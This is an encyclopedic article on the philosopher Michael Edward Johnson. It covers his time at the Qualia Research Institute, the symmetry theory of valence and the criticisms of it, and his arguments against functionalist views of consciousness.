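# Michael Edward Johnson: career and work on consciousness

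## Career from the first essays to independent research

Michael Edward Johnson is an American philosopher who studies consciousness outside academia. He co-founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small nonprofit in San Francisco, and left before June 2023. He publishes most of his work on his blog, Opentheory. His best-known idea is the symmetry theory of valence, according to which the pleasantness of an experience corresponds to the symmetry of the mathematical object that represents it. Closer To Truth's catalogue of explanations of consciousness includes the theory in *QRI’s State Space Qualia Formalism Valence Realism*. People read Johnson largely because he offers a definite answer to the question of what gives experiences their valence, which he calls "the biggest mystery hiding in plain sight".

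Johnson uses the term "qualia" throughout his work to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a pain. In 2019, Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked him to define consciousness. Johnson replied that a thing is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that thing. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, his co-founder at QRI, published the transcript in *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019).

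Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. The pain of a burnt hand has negative valence, and a warm bath has positive valence for most people. Johnson regards valence as a real feature of the world that a mathematical theory could describe, much as physicists describe electromagnetism. He told Perry that QRI started with valence because it matters so much ethically and because he thought it was the easiest part of experience to reverse engineer.

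Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state results from bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and later avoidance. A computer running the right program would then be conscious, whatever its hardware. Johnson disagrees, and thinks a system's physical makeup determines what it feels.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Plant (2019) explains in *Doing Good Badly?* that they choose among the world's problems by asking how large, solvable and neglected each one is. Johnson addressed his early writing on valence to this movement, and much of his audience has come from it.

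### Background and the 2015 essay

Johnson's published biographies name no degree, university or earlier employer. He came closest to describing his training on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, where he wrote as MikeJohnson that "my background is in the philosophy of science". He offered this as a partial apology after a reader pressed him for a neuroscientific reason why the symmetry theory should be true. He explained that he was more willing than a neuroscientist might be to treat some truths about nature as brute facts.

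Other people introduce him more grandly, as a "philosopher and neuroscientist" in the short biography *Michael Johnson*, and the host of The Metagame's podcast episode *Qualia Formalism & the Symmetry Theory of Valence* adds "entrepreneur". The Future of Life Institute's page for the 2019 interview, *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, lists his interests as neuroscience, philosophy of mind and complexity theory. "Neuroscientist" probably describes his subject better than his training. In the same EA Forum discussion, he declined to say how two brain networks might interact, admitting that he had only a general sense of their structure. He described his special contribution as helping to build a formal theory and better biological measures of suffering.

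He also had friends at Leverage, an organisation that experimented with new methods of research and self-improvement. Johnson recalled on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI and rationality, that he had attended a neuroscience reading group at Leverage for a few months. He thought Leverage was a good-faith attempt to solve hard problems, but disliked how little it published.

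He came to the subject through the practical question of how people who want to do the most good should measure it. The usual unit in health economics is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines the length and quality of life in one number. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year that illness makes half as good counts as half. This lets economists compare a drug that prolongs life with an operation that relieves pain. But according to *Health and happiness research topics*, a series on health metrics, QALY scores tend to misjudge how much a condition affects overall wellbeing.

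Benjamin Todd (2015), in *We care about WALYs not QALYs*, complained that journalists took effective altruists to be maximising QALYs, which cover only health, when most of them cared about wellbeing as a whole. Johnson's essay of that year, "Effective Altruism, and building a better QALY", raised the more basic problem that effective altruists were trying to increase happiness and reduce suffering without a precise definition of either. Widening the measure from health to wellbeing, as Todd wanted, does not solve this problem, because a better questionnaire still records what people report or prefer, and there is no independent standard to check the answers against. Animals, and people who cannot communicate, cannot answer a questionnaire at all.

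If this diagnosis is right, a better index isn't worth building until there is a theory of what valence is. Johnson published his attempt at such a theory, a short book called *Principia Qualia*, on his blog in November 2016.

### From two blogs to an institute

Gómez Emilsson had been working on similar questions. He held a master's degree in computational psychology from Stanford, had co-founded the Stanford Transhumanist Association, and had written about consciousness on his blog, Qualia Computing, since 2015. The two men wrote independently at first. By 2017 they were collaborating, and Romeo Stevens joined them that year.

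In July 2017 Johnson signed an essay as a member of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), almost a year and a half before QRI legally existed. *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (Johnson, 2017) criticised the functionalism of that institute, a Berlin group that studied how best to reduce suffering. Gómez Emilsson posted the essay on Qualia Computing. In *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024* (2024), he mentions that he and Johnson attended the 2018 Science of Consciousness conference in Tucson together. Adam Safron, whose theoretical work on consciousness Johnson would later cite, went with them.

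Johnson, Gómez Emilsson and Stevens incorporated QRI in December 2018 as a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. The EA Forum's reference entry on QRI lists all three men as founders, while QRI's own wiki lists only Gómez Emilsson and Johnson.

Johnson was QRI's executive director, and in the 2019 interview he both explained the organisation's work and spoke as one of its theorists. He said QRI wanted to do for the study of consciousness what chemistry had done for alchemy. The plan had what he called a "full stack", in which better philosophy of mind should lead to better theories of the brain, and those theories should make it possible to build better devices. This also gave outsiders a way to judge QRI, because sound philosophy should eventually produce useful neuroscience.

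The founders chose to work outside academia, though they collaborated with university laboratories. They wanted to pursue questions for which they thought academic careers left little room, and to use material they did not expect journals to print, such as detailed reports of psychedelic experiences. Until August 2020, all of the Qualia Research Institute's original research appeared first on the two founders' blogs, according to its FAQ. This let Johnson publish long speculative works quickly, but his main ideas reached the public without journal peer review.

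QRI stayed very small. It took on three interns in May 2019 and hired one of them, Quintin Frerichs, as its first full-time employee that July. By January 2020 it was holding a fundraiser to keep paying him. It took on fifteen more interns in two rounds, in the spring and summer of 2020.

From its founding to early 2021, QRI spent about $125,000, or roughly $62,500 a year. It spent the money on Frerichs's salary, a part-time salary for a second staff member, intern stipends, equipment, software and travel. Johnson had apparently run the organisation without a salary, since neither he nor Gómez Emilsson is on that list and QRI planned to use new money first to begin paying its core team.

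In early 2021 QRI set out to raise $1.5 million, twelve times its total spending until then. Together with its reserves, this would have supported the existing team for two years and paid for a signal processing engineer, a computational neuroscientist and a software engineer. QRI wanted the money partly for computing power, because several of its analyses of brain scans had each taken more than a week to run. When a reader of the announcement on LessWrong urged QRI to do more ordinary neuroscience, Johnson pointed to its announced collaborations with Johns Hopkins, Harvard and Imperial College London.

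By then QRI had recruited a board of advisers who were unusually prominent for an organization with its budget. The five members were Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Robin Carhart-Harris, who headed the Centre for Psychedelic Research at Imperial College London; Scott Alexander, who wrote the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten; David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates the abolition of suffering; and Shamil Chandaria, a strategic adviser at the AI company DeepMind.

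### Handing over and leaving

Johnson stepped down as executive director of QRI in December 2020. His successor, Andrew Zuckerman, had studied computer science at Harvard and had been one of QRI's first three interns. Johnson (2021) announced the change on 25 January 2021 in *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI's New Executive Director*. He recalled that QRI had brought Zuckerman in to make an explanatory video, and that within three weeks Johnson had privately settled on him as a future director. Johnson became co-director of research with Gómez Emilsson. He wanted to return to the "deep work" he believed had been his most valuable contribution.

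In the same announcement, Johnson said he had meant QRI to develop a new science of consciousness, use the results to improve people's health and wellbeing, and take on what he called grand questions about how best to optimise the universe. He counted among his colleagues committed hedonistic utilitarians, for whom only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter, but placed himself closer to virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

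With more time for research, he published a primer on the symmetry theory in July 2021. He later posted the material on the EA Forum, where readers criticized its confident tone and undefined terms, and he spent days answering them. Johnson came to think that he had misjudged the audience. He had written the text as "home team content" for his blog and QRI's website, and had posted it unchanged to people who shared few of its premises.

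He was still speaking for QRI in those exchanges, so he left between the second half of 2021 and June 2023. Qualia Research Institute's wiki article *PrincipiaQualia* describes his June 2023 paper as having appeared after he left. In an undated LessWrong comment about the future of civilisation, Johnson mentioned that he had left QRI's board and "ended all affiliation" with it, and he asked potential collaborators to contact him directly. Neither the article nor the comment gives a reason for his departure.

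Johnson and the Qualia Research Institute have continued to use each other's work. The institute credits him in its wiki with a crucial part in shaping its basic concepts, and considers most of what he has written since leaving compatible with its own views. Johnson has recommended a paper by "my former colleague Andres" to readers who want an argument against computational theories of consciousness.

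### Independent work since 2023

In May 2023 Johnson published an essay on autism as a "disorder of dimensionality", which he discussed in the podcast episode *Tanha with neuroscientist Michael Johnson*. In June he released "Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence", a shorter restatement of the 2016 book. On 12 July he published "Principles of Vasocomputation", in which he proposed that muscle cells around blood vessels help hold the brain's predictions in place.

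He signed the July essay under the name Symmetry Institute. There is little other public record of the institute, and he did not mention it in the biography he supplied with his next long paper, *A Paradigm for AI Consciousness* (Johnson, 2024). In that paper he turned to whether computers could have experiences, and cited twelve of his own works.

Johnson's work on blood vessels brought him a different audience. In late 2024, Jonny Miller's newsletter *Meet the Man Reimagining Neuroscience* presented him to readers interested in breathwork and the nervous system, describing him as a theorist of how the body stores trauma. Miller was enthusiastic but said the medical promise depended on someone testing and validating the claims. Johnson revised his essay on 6 April 2025, according to *Sources & further reading*, a bibliography on a website that teaches his theory.

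He has also discussed the theory with biologists. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Michael Johnson 1*, he and Michael Levin, who studies how cells coordinate to build and repair bodies, compared their ideas about stress. Johnson wondered whether different tissues might pass stress to one another at varying rates of exchange. Levin asked about the evidence, including whether anyone had measured how tightly the vascular system works as a single unit, but Johnson had seen no such measurement. A second conversation, Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Michael Johnson 2*, dealt with whether single cells are conscious.

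On 12 December 2025, Johnson appeared on The Trajectory, a podcast about what kinds of intelligence should succeed humanity, in a two-hour episode titled *Symmetry, Beauty, and the Shape of Consciousness* (2025). He described his work in the episode as "how to turn consciousness into a real science". The host, Daniel Faggella, still introduced him through the symmetry theory and his time at QRI, although Johnson had published the theory two years before QRI was incorporated and had left QRI at least two years before the interview.

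Johnson has written on LessWrong that he now hopes to reach language models. He expects them to build up knowledge increasingly by arguing with one another, and he thinks a single true statement about consciousness could keep winning these arguments and so shape what the models conclude. He thinks models would be bad at finding such statements but good at using them, so he wants to supply some. He added that he had made a mistake by storing important results in PDF files, because he had just learned that the main collections of training text did not yet draw on PDFs.

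## Principia Qualia and the symmetry theory of valence

Johnson began *Principia Qualia* with what neuroscientists knew in 2016 about pleasure and pain. Many of them explain valence by how it helps the animal. A good mood makes people open to new experiences and a low mood makes them cautious, so valence may help a brain decide whether to explore. Johnson accepted such accounts as rules of thumb, but they have exceptions. Drug addicts can crave drugs they hardly enjoy, and advanced meditators report deep enjoyment with almost no craving.

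Other researchers have looked for pleasure centres in the brain. They have found regions that contribute to pleasure but do not always produce it, and some of these also contribute to pain. Johnson's view, quoted in the Qualia Research Institute's summary of the book, was that "we don't have a clue" what makes a region a pleasure centre. A brain map can label a spot where stimulation makes a patient feel good, but it doesn't explain why activity there feels good when similar activity elsewhere feels bad or like nothing.

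### A law for any conscious system

Johnson therefore wanted a law of valence that would hold for people, animals, aliens and conscious machines. He took as his model integrated information theory, in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposes that the structure of a system's internal cause-and-effect relations determines its consciousness. Tononi starts from five properties that he thinks every experience has. One is integration, meaning, for example, that a person sees a red ball as a single thing rather than seeing its redness and roundness separately. He turns each property into a requirement on physical systems, and defines a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. The calculation also yields a mathematical object, which Tononi intends as an exact description of the experience.

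Johnson agreed with the theory's goal but thought its mathematics was flawed. Tononi had changed the formula for Φ with each revision of the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had also described a simple kind of network, the expander graph, that would be far more conscious than a human brain if the formula were correct.

Johnson split the problem of consciousness into eight sub-problems. Some concern physics: which description of reality to start from, which physical things count towards consciousness, at what scale to look, and where one mind ends and another begins. Others concern how to turn facts about a physical system into a mathematical object, and what space of possible experiences that object belongs to. The "translation problem" is how to work out which features of the object match which features of the experience. Johnson claimed that a full theory must solve all eight,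 and that solving them might be enough. By his count, Tononi's theory directly addresses five. Johnson proposed the symmetry theory as an answer to one part of the translation problem, while most of the other sub-problems were still open.

### Three premises and four distinctions

The second part of the book is about valence. Gómez Emilsson put a long extract from it on his blog the next year, as *Principia Qualia* (Johnson, 2017). Johnson rests the argument on three premises:

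- Qualia formalism: for every conscious experience there is a mathematical object "isomorphic" to it. Two things are isomorphic when their parts correspond one to one and the relations between the parts correspond too, as an accurate seating plan corresponds to the seats in a theatre.
- Qualia structuralism: this object has a rich structure. Johnson noted that colours combine like vectors and that people experience space geometrically, and he guessed that experience as a whole has a geometry.
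- Valence realism: pleasantness is a definite property of an experience, and a suitable measure could put a value on it.

In QRI's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez Emilsson said that if QRI was "married to" one idea, it was qualia formalism.

Johnson defended each premise by asking what would follow if it were false. Without formalism, there would be no exact knowledge of consciousness to discover, which he thought unlikely given the history of science. Without structuralism, people could not predict as well as they do which experiences they will like. Without valence realism, nobody could say much about ethics with confidence, yet people behave as if some experiences really are better than others. The point about prediction is decent evidence that experience has patterns, but the other two arguments are weaker. Success in physics is a good reason to try to quantify consciousness,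 but it is little evidence that the attempt will work. And people could have firm preferences between experiences even if "pleasantness" were a loose name for several different things.

Nobody has constructed the mathematical object that the premises describe, but Johnson argued that if it matches the experience exactly, any clean distinction among qualia must also apply to the mathematics. He proposed four such distinctions. A quality can be local, like a patch of green, or global, like a mood that affects the whole experience. It can also be simple or complex, be atomic or made of parts, and seem important or trivial. Johnson judged valence to be global, simple, atomic and important, and looked for a mathematical property of the same kind. QRI describes the expected result as a "clean signature" of valence in the mathematics. Johnson proposed that this property was symmetry, so that the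 more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience.

### Whether the argument leads to symmetry

The four distinctions do not single out symmetry. The object's number of dimensions, its overall size and Φ are all properties of the whole, and each is a single number that a mathematician might well find important. The word "important" is also a problem, because an isomorphism preserves structure, and how much a property matters to people isn't part of that structure. Pain matters enormously to the person who feels it, but that doesn't tell us which features of an abstract object a mathematician would find interesting.

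Johnson wrote that there was not enough information to "formally deduce" the property, and he used the distinctions as one of six sources of hints. The most distinctive of the others was what he called the non-adaptedness principle. Evolution should make things pleasant roughly to the extent that seeking them helped our ancestors reproduce, so anything much more or less pleasant than that may reveal something about valence itself. His main example was music. Infants of two to four months respond to consonance, a little dissonance can ruin a piece, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing one. Johnson also noted how often beautiful mathematics describes the physical world. He concluded that the property should involve regularity, elegance or harmony.

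Symmetry fits this description, but so do several related properties. Also, the evidence from music concerns sounds, while the theory concerns the representation of a whole experience. In 2018, a reader of the extract suggested that symmetry might merely trigger pleasure, and pointed out that rage, fear and even pain can feel good when people stop suppressing them.

People also don't simply prefer more regular things. Yanagisawa (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential*, asked 20 students to rate 48 butterfly outlines for novelty, complexity and beauty on nine-point scales. Beauty ratings peaked at moderate levels of novelty and complexity combined. A curve with a peak accounted for 58% of the variation in average beauty scores, and a straight line for less than 1%. This result is compatible with Johnson's theory, since a moderately complex butterfly might produce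 the most symmetrical state in the viewer's brain. But the same difference between a stimulus and the experience it produces weakens Johnson's own evidence from music.

Johnson anticipated the objection that perfect order is dull. He answered that boredom evolved to stop animals from getting stuck in states of pure symmetry, and that composers avoid it with syncopation and small imperfections. This is plausible, but it lets the theory accommodate both pleasant patterns and tedious ones. In 2021, Scott Alexander pressed QRI on similar counterexamples and asked how literally it took the theory, as Gómez Emilsson recounts in *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (Qualia Computing, 2021).

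Symmetry might also matter for experience in general. The preprint *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* uses symmetry to characterise the structure of all kinds of qualia, with no special link to pleasantness. If that approach is right, symmetry alone would not distinguish valence from other aspects of experience.

### Measuring symmetry

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves it looking the same. An object's symmetries together form its symmetry group, and the size of the group is the number of symmetries. A square has eight, as Axiom Academy's *Symmetry Detective* shows with numbered corners. Four are rotations, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The other four are reflections, two across the diagonals and two across the lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides.

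Pulling one corner of the square outward along its diagonal turns the square into a kite. Any transformation that moves the stretched corner to another position now changes the figure, so the symmetry group shrinks from eight transformations to two: doing nothing and reflecting across that diagonal. If the corner moves off the diagonal instead, only doing nothing is left.

Moving the corner by a millimetre shrinks the group as much as moving it by a metre, so an almost perfect square scores the same as a long, thin kite. But pleasantness seems to change by degrees, and a brain is never perfectly regular. In his 2023 restatement of the book, Johnson called the size of the symmetry group the "gold standard" for his theory but admitted that it might be impossible to calculate for the foreseeable future. He noted that each added point is another chance to break a symmetry, while added dimensions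 create many more possible symmetries (a cube has 48). He did not know which effect would be greater in an object as large as a human experience. He suggested approximations, chiefly compressibility, or how much a description of the object can be shortened without losing information.

The number of symmetries also depends on what the object includes. The corners of a square have eight symmetries if the distances between them are fixed, but 24 if the distances are left out and the points are interchangeable. The theory therefore makes no definite prediction until someone settles which object represents an experience. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* acknowledges that the theory would be ill-defined if this choice were arbitrary. QRI reports that Johnson suggested in a private conversation in 2024 that the choice may become trivial once the physics is known, because the right object may simply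 be the physical description of whatever is conscious. Until then, QRI would prefer the object that requires the least transformation of the physical data. It expects plausible candidates to have similar amounts of symmetry, but has no worked example to show this.

### Pleasant, unpleasant and neutral

Johnson paired pleasant experiences with symmetry, unpleasant ones with antisymmetry and neutral ones with asymmetry. His examples were a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise. In this view, an unpleasant experience has many patterns that clash, while a neutral one has little pattern.

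The size of a symmetry group cannot represent pain by itself, because a random jumble already has the smallest possible group, with one member, and no lower score is left. Johnson therefore needed a second quantity for pain. He said in the book that negative valence could be formalised too, but he declined to do so because he feared that publishing a precise method for producing suffering might be dangerous.

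QRI later tried to measure all three in the brain. The method, which Johnson described in his 2021 primer on the theory, builds on the work of the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who treats the brain's wiring as resonating at its own set of frequencies, like a guitar string. Her technique breaks a brain scan down into these harmonics and gives the strength of each. Gómez Emilsson proposed comparing every pair of harmonics and adding up the consonance, dissonance and noise between them to give a "Consonance Dissonance Noise Signature". This is tricky even for a single musical chord. Two notes with frequencies in the ratio 3:2 sound consonant, and 3001:2000 sounds almost identical, though it is a far more complicated fraction. A usable measure has to change smoothly even when the complexity of the fraction jumps, which is the same problem as with the nearly perfect square.

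In the primer, Johnson said that this gave QRI "a full empirical theory of suffering" and that dissonance in the brain and suffering always occur together.

### Proposed tests and their results

In 2016 Johnson proposed three tests that did not require the true mathematical object. They assume that symmetry in one part or at one scale of the brain goes with symmetry elsewhere, and that symmetry in brain activity roughly tracks symmetry in the object. These assumptions make experiments possible, but a supporter could also blame them for a failed test.

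His first prediction was that more pleasant brain states should be more compressible, if researchers control for how conscious the person is. The control matters because brain activity also becomes more regular in dreamless sleep. Even with this control, the test can't distinguish agony from bliss if both are equally compressible. Johnson himself argued that extreme experiences carry little information whether they are very good or very bad, and a reader on LessWrong made the same point with the example of a hurt toe that drives out every other thought.

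He also proposed stimulating the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, with weak magnetic pulses. One pattern would combine whole-number frequencies such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hertz, and the other slightly mistuned ones such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and 7.99. On his theory, the tuned pattern should feel much better. A clear difference would be striking because the patterns are otherwise so alike. But a 1-hertz pulse and a 1.01-hertz pulse take 100 seconds to drift apart by one full cycle, so short sessions would hardly distinguish the patterns. Johnson thought the experiment might need custom hardware, and he could not afford it.

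The cheapest test would use an earpiece, sold by Nervana, that stimulates the vagus nerve in time with music. Johnson predicted that harmonious music would feel best with synchronised stimulation, less good with a simple unsynchronised pattern or one matched to different music, and worse again with a dissonant pattern. He expected dissonant noise with dissonant stimulation to feel "pretty awful". The first four conditions all use harmonious music, so differences between them could reveal an effect of the stimulation. The fifth proves little, because the noise would be unpleasant on its own.

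Gómez Emilsson later suggested a sharper test on the EA Forum. If pleasure centres work by producing harmony, then creating large-scale harmony should feel good even when those centres are suppressed, and activating them should not feel good when something prevents the harmony. The test would distinguish the symmetry theory from accounts that attribute pleasure to the centres themselves.

As of December 2026, neither QRI nor anyone else appears to have published results from any of these tests. In 2021 a doctoral student in neuroscience asked Johnson on the EA Forum why QRI had not simply scanned people while they felt peaceful and while they suffered, to see whether its signature changed. He replied that the team was analysing scans of people who had taken MDMA and of meditators in jhana, states of deep and often blissful absorption. He called the early results promising and hoped to have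 a paper under review in six months, but said QRI still had to check its algorithm on sound recordings before relying on it for brains. When the student recommended cheaper recordings from the scalp, he answered that they could not locate brain activity precisely enough.

Other researchers have since studied the same kind of meditation. *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing in Jhana* describes 29 sessions with one meditator who had practised for more than 20,000 hours. The researchers compared the meditator's ratings of each session with several measures of how brain areas interact. Such data could help to test Johnson's theory, but the researchers did not set out to relate symmetry to pleasantness, and results from one person would be weak evidence for a universal law.

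### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism of the book came from a reviewer on LessWrong. She thought the eight sub-problems were a good start and valence realism a hypothesis worth pursuing, but she objected to building up from physics. She argued that physics itself depends on conscious observations, so a theory of consciousness that starts from physics should also account for those observations. She also thought Johnson had jumped from physics to feeling without explaining the levels between them, and that his theory implied a uniform rock would be happy. She valued interesting experiences, which seemed to her closer to complexity than to simplicity, and thought maximising symmetry would be a bad idea. Johnson himself had noticed that in Tononi's theory, raising symmetry to the maximum makes Φ fall rapidly, so the most pleasant possible system would be barely conscious.

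Johnson replied that his aim was knowledge and that the book does not recommend filling the universe with pleasure. He thought symmetry might help with the missing levels because it often appears at several scales at once. That is a reason for hope, but it does not supply the missing explanation. He also recommended the 2023 paper as clearer about its motivation and better on tests. The rock is not a serious problem for the theory, which applies only where there is an experience to represent, but it is more of a problem for the tests, which use physical symmetry as a stand-in.

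Another reader on LessWrong doubted in 2021 that there was anything simple to find. He answered the complaint that happiness has no precise definition by saying that he had just made crepes without a precise definition of a crepe. A recipe is a short and useful description, but it does not reveal an essence of crepes, and he expected descriptions of consciousness to be similar. He noted that colour perception varies between people, changes with brain damage and depends on many interlocking mechanisms. One of Johnson's colleagues responded that chemists before the periodic table could have dismissed the search for a definition of gold in the same way. Johnson conceded that consciousness might resemble either electromagnetism, which has a deep structure, or the "vital force" that biologists once believed in, which had none, and he wanted to do the work that would show which. That is a fair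 defence of the research, but it leaves qualia formalism unproven.

A third critic on the same site expected valence to be part of the brain's calculations, since suffering changes what people do. He compared the symmetry theory to judging how well a player is doing at Super Mario from the overall pattern of bits in the computer's memory. He argued that no single neuron could easily detect a pattern spread across the whole brain, and asked how such a pattern could make anyone pull a hand from a fire. Johnson suggested that small regions, larger circuits and the whole brain might each move towards greater symmetry, passing information up and down between them. He admitted that the interaction between these scales was far from simple, and he did not give a detailed mechanism.

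The same critic complained that Johnson called the theory a "crisp formalism" without defining symmetry precisely. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that it was a hypothesis, not a theory, and that it was no clearer why symmetry should feel like something than why firing neurons should. A sympathetic reader answered that a fundamental law would be more appealing than a map of reward centres, but did not know whether it solved that problem. Johnson accepted part of the criticism. He called his idea a "dependent formalism" because it depends on a full theory of consciousness that does not yet exist, and said that the right measure of symmetry should be obvious once that theory exists. He also allowed that the idea could be wrong about what pleasure is and still be useful, if brains happen to work by seeking harmony.

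## The case against functionalism and the view of AI consciousness

The symmetry theory can be true only if there are exact facts about how experiences feel. In his July 2017 essay on the Foundational Research Institute, Johnson objected that its main writer on consciousness denied such facts. The institute worked on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Johnson admired its goal but thought it could not pursue that goal with a concept of suffering that people could define as they liked. He said much of his criticism also applied to larger organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. The Foundational Research Institute's co-founder Brian Tomasik and executive director Max Daniel read drafts of the essay.

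### Tomasik's position

Tomasik compares consciousness to life. Biologists explain growth and reproduction without an extra ingredient called life, and they can disagree about whether a virus is alive while agreeing on everything it does. Tomasik thinks "conscious" is a similar label for a loose collection of processes, and that asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table.

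He does not conclude that suffering is unreal or unimportant. He is certain that he is conscious, and he infers from neuroscience that his consciousness consists of operations in his brain. In his view, consciousness is what certain computations are like from the inside. He thinks people must still decide which computations to care about, guided by empathy, fairness between different kinds of beings, and what scientists learn about minds. This position requires no additions to physics, and it does not exclude a being from moral concern merely because it is made of unfamiliar material.

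### Can a loose definition settle disputes?

Johnson answered with an invented word, "gnireffus" ("suffering" backwards). In his example, a campaigner says that gnireffus is the worst thing in the cosmos and that everyone should work to prevent it, but that nobody can objectively tell where it occurs. Listeners would reasonably ask what they were supposed to prevent. Johnson suspected that the institute relied on people's sense that suffering is real while holding a theory that did not support that sense.

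Daniel replied that people talk about tables without an exact definition, so they should be able to talk about suffering too. Johnson thought the comparison failed outside familiar cases. People can rely on ordinary usage to identify a table in a kitchen, but it is little help with suffering in simulated brains, advanced AI and even video game characters, which the institute wanted to discuss.

Johnson's best example was a disagreement between Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who both regard consciousness as computation. Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky was confident that they cannot suffer because they lack higher-order reasoning. If no fact about suffering decides between them, each can only appeal to intuition. Johnson expected such disagreements to get worse when the disputed minds were artificial. He also warned that three beliefs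 could together justify almost anything: that suffering is what is bad, that people must eliminate it, and that each person decides what counts as suffering.

This is a real drawback of Tomasik's view, but it does not show that the view is false. If there is no exact fact about whether a borderline creature suffers, a theory that gives a definite answer is wrong about that creature. The argument also applies more to the denial of exact facts than to functionalism itself. A functionalist could hold that some precisely specified computation is always painful, and that scientists have yet to find out which.

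The institute's researchers replied that their work did not depend on Tomasik's metaphysics. This is a good defence of much of it, because someone can study how conflicts between powerful AI systems might lead to large-scale harm without first defining suffering exactly. The defence is weaker when the question is whether a particular machine can be harmed at all.

Johnson later framed the disagreement as a thought experiment on LessWrong. A person goes into cryogenic sleep, wakes after scientists have solved consciousness, and opens the standard textbook. Johnson asks whether it contains equations or essays on how people were confused by a word. He expects equations closely related to those of physics, and perhaps the same equations seen from another perspective. The question is a good way to find out what someone believes, but their answer is not evidence about which textbook scientists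 will write.

### The bag of popcorn

Johnson also argued that there is no fact about which computation a physical object is running, and he considered this the central issue in the dispute. Functionalists need such a fact because they say that the right computation produces consciousness.

Johnson asked readers to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. As the kernels move, someone could write a table that matches each arrangement, in order, to a step of a program. If the program simulates a person under torture, then according to this table the bag has just run that simulation. With another table, the same shaking simulates a pleasant afternoon. If one table is as good as another, nobody can say whether shaking the bag hurt anyone. Antognini presents an argument of this kind, known as the triviality argument, as a reason to think that computation alone cannot produce consciousness.

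Tomasik had already accepted the main premise, writing that there is "no objective meaning" to the computation a physical system implements, unless one means the equations of physics that govern it. Johnson concluded that Tomasik's next task, working out which computations matter most, was "provably impossible" because any object would always be running several computations.

For a more formal version he turned to Gordon McCabe, who asked in 2004 whether a computer could create a universe by simulating one. McCabe's argument has two steps:

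- A memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as an electrical state, but many slightly different states count as the same digit. The exact physics and the digits therefore do not correspond one to one.
- A row of digits represents a number only under some convention. The row 10000001 is 129 in plain binary, −127 in the usual scheme for negative numbers, and −1 in an older scheme where the first digit is a minus sign.

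If those digits stand for the temperature in a simulated storm, the electricity alone does not determine whether the storm is hot or freezing. McCabe concluded that a simulation is physically only a process in the computer's circuits and does not acquire the properties of the thing it simulates.

The first step is not a problem by itself. Countless arrangements of molecules give a cup of tea the same temperature, yet its temperature is still an objective fact. The second step is more serious, but a functionalist doesn't have to care what the digits stand for. If feelings depend on how states cause one another, the machine can have the relevant pattern of causes whether a programmer reads a row of digits as 129 or −127.

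### Which interpretations count

The usual answer to the popcorn argument is that a computation includes what a system would have done with other inputs, as well as what it did. A program that adds 2 and 3 would have given a different result for 2 and 4. The popcorn table covers only one shake of one bag and leaves out what would have happened with a different input. Whoever writes the table also has to work out every step of the program beforehand, so the writer, rather than the popcorn, does the computing.

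Other philosophers have restricted the allowed interpretations in more detail. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose work Johnson cites in his 2024 paper on AI, counts something as a computer only if it is a mechanism with the function of processing states according to a rule, which excludes popcorn because it has no such function.

These restrictions rule out the popcorn example but leave some ambiguity, and how much depends on what the machine does with the digits. The same adding circuit works whether 10000001 means 129 or −127, so an observer who watched only that circuit could not tell which number was intended. A circuit that checks whether one number is larger than another does distinguish the two readings.

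Tomasik replied that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. Johnson agreed and urged him to turn the idea into a system. One could give less weight to interpretations that need longer tables, which would leave almost no weight for the interpretation that the popcorn is being tortured. But someone has to choose how to measure length, and people who use different measures could disagree about a borderline machine, just as Tomasik and Yudkowsky disagreed about animals.

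Johnson was too quick to call the functionalist's task provably impossible. He showed that an unrestricted definition of computation does not work, but a restricted one might. He faces a similar problem, since he relies on physics to determine the right mathematical object for an experience. A functionalist can likewise hope that facts about cause and effect will determine the right computation.

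Johnson also used puzzles from Scott Aaronson to show how strange functionalism becomes when people take it literally. A computer might simulate a brain in encrypted form, so that its activity looks like random shuffling without the key, and the only key might be in another galaxy. Would anyone be having experiences? If a computer runs the simulation three times to guard against errors, does it create three minds? A quantum computer might also run the simulation forwards and then backwards, undoing every step. Johnson suggested that if suffering is a computation, it might be reversible, which would make s-risks less serious than the institute thought. This does not necessarily follow, because the simulated person may still have been in pain before the computation was undone.

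### Programs and computers

Johnson did not conclude from this that machines cannot feel. His proposed law of valence applies to them too, and in *Principia Qualia* he argued that people cannot properly choose values for an AI without understanding valence. A developer who wants an AI to increase happiness has to specify what happiness is. A theory of valence would help, but it would not make an AI pursue the goal, and many people want more from the future than pleasant experiences. Johnson has since made the more modest claim that alignment research and consciousness research are different subjects but "not orthogonal".

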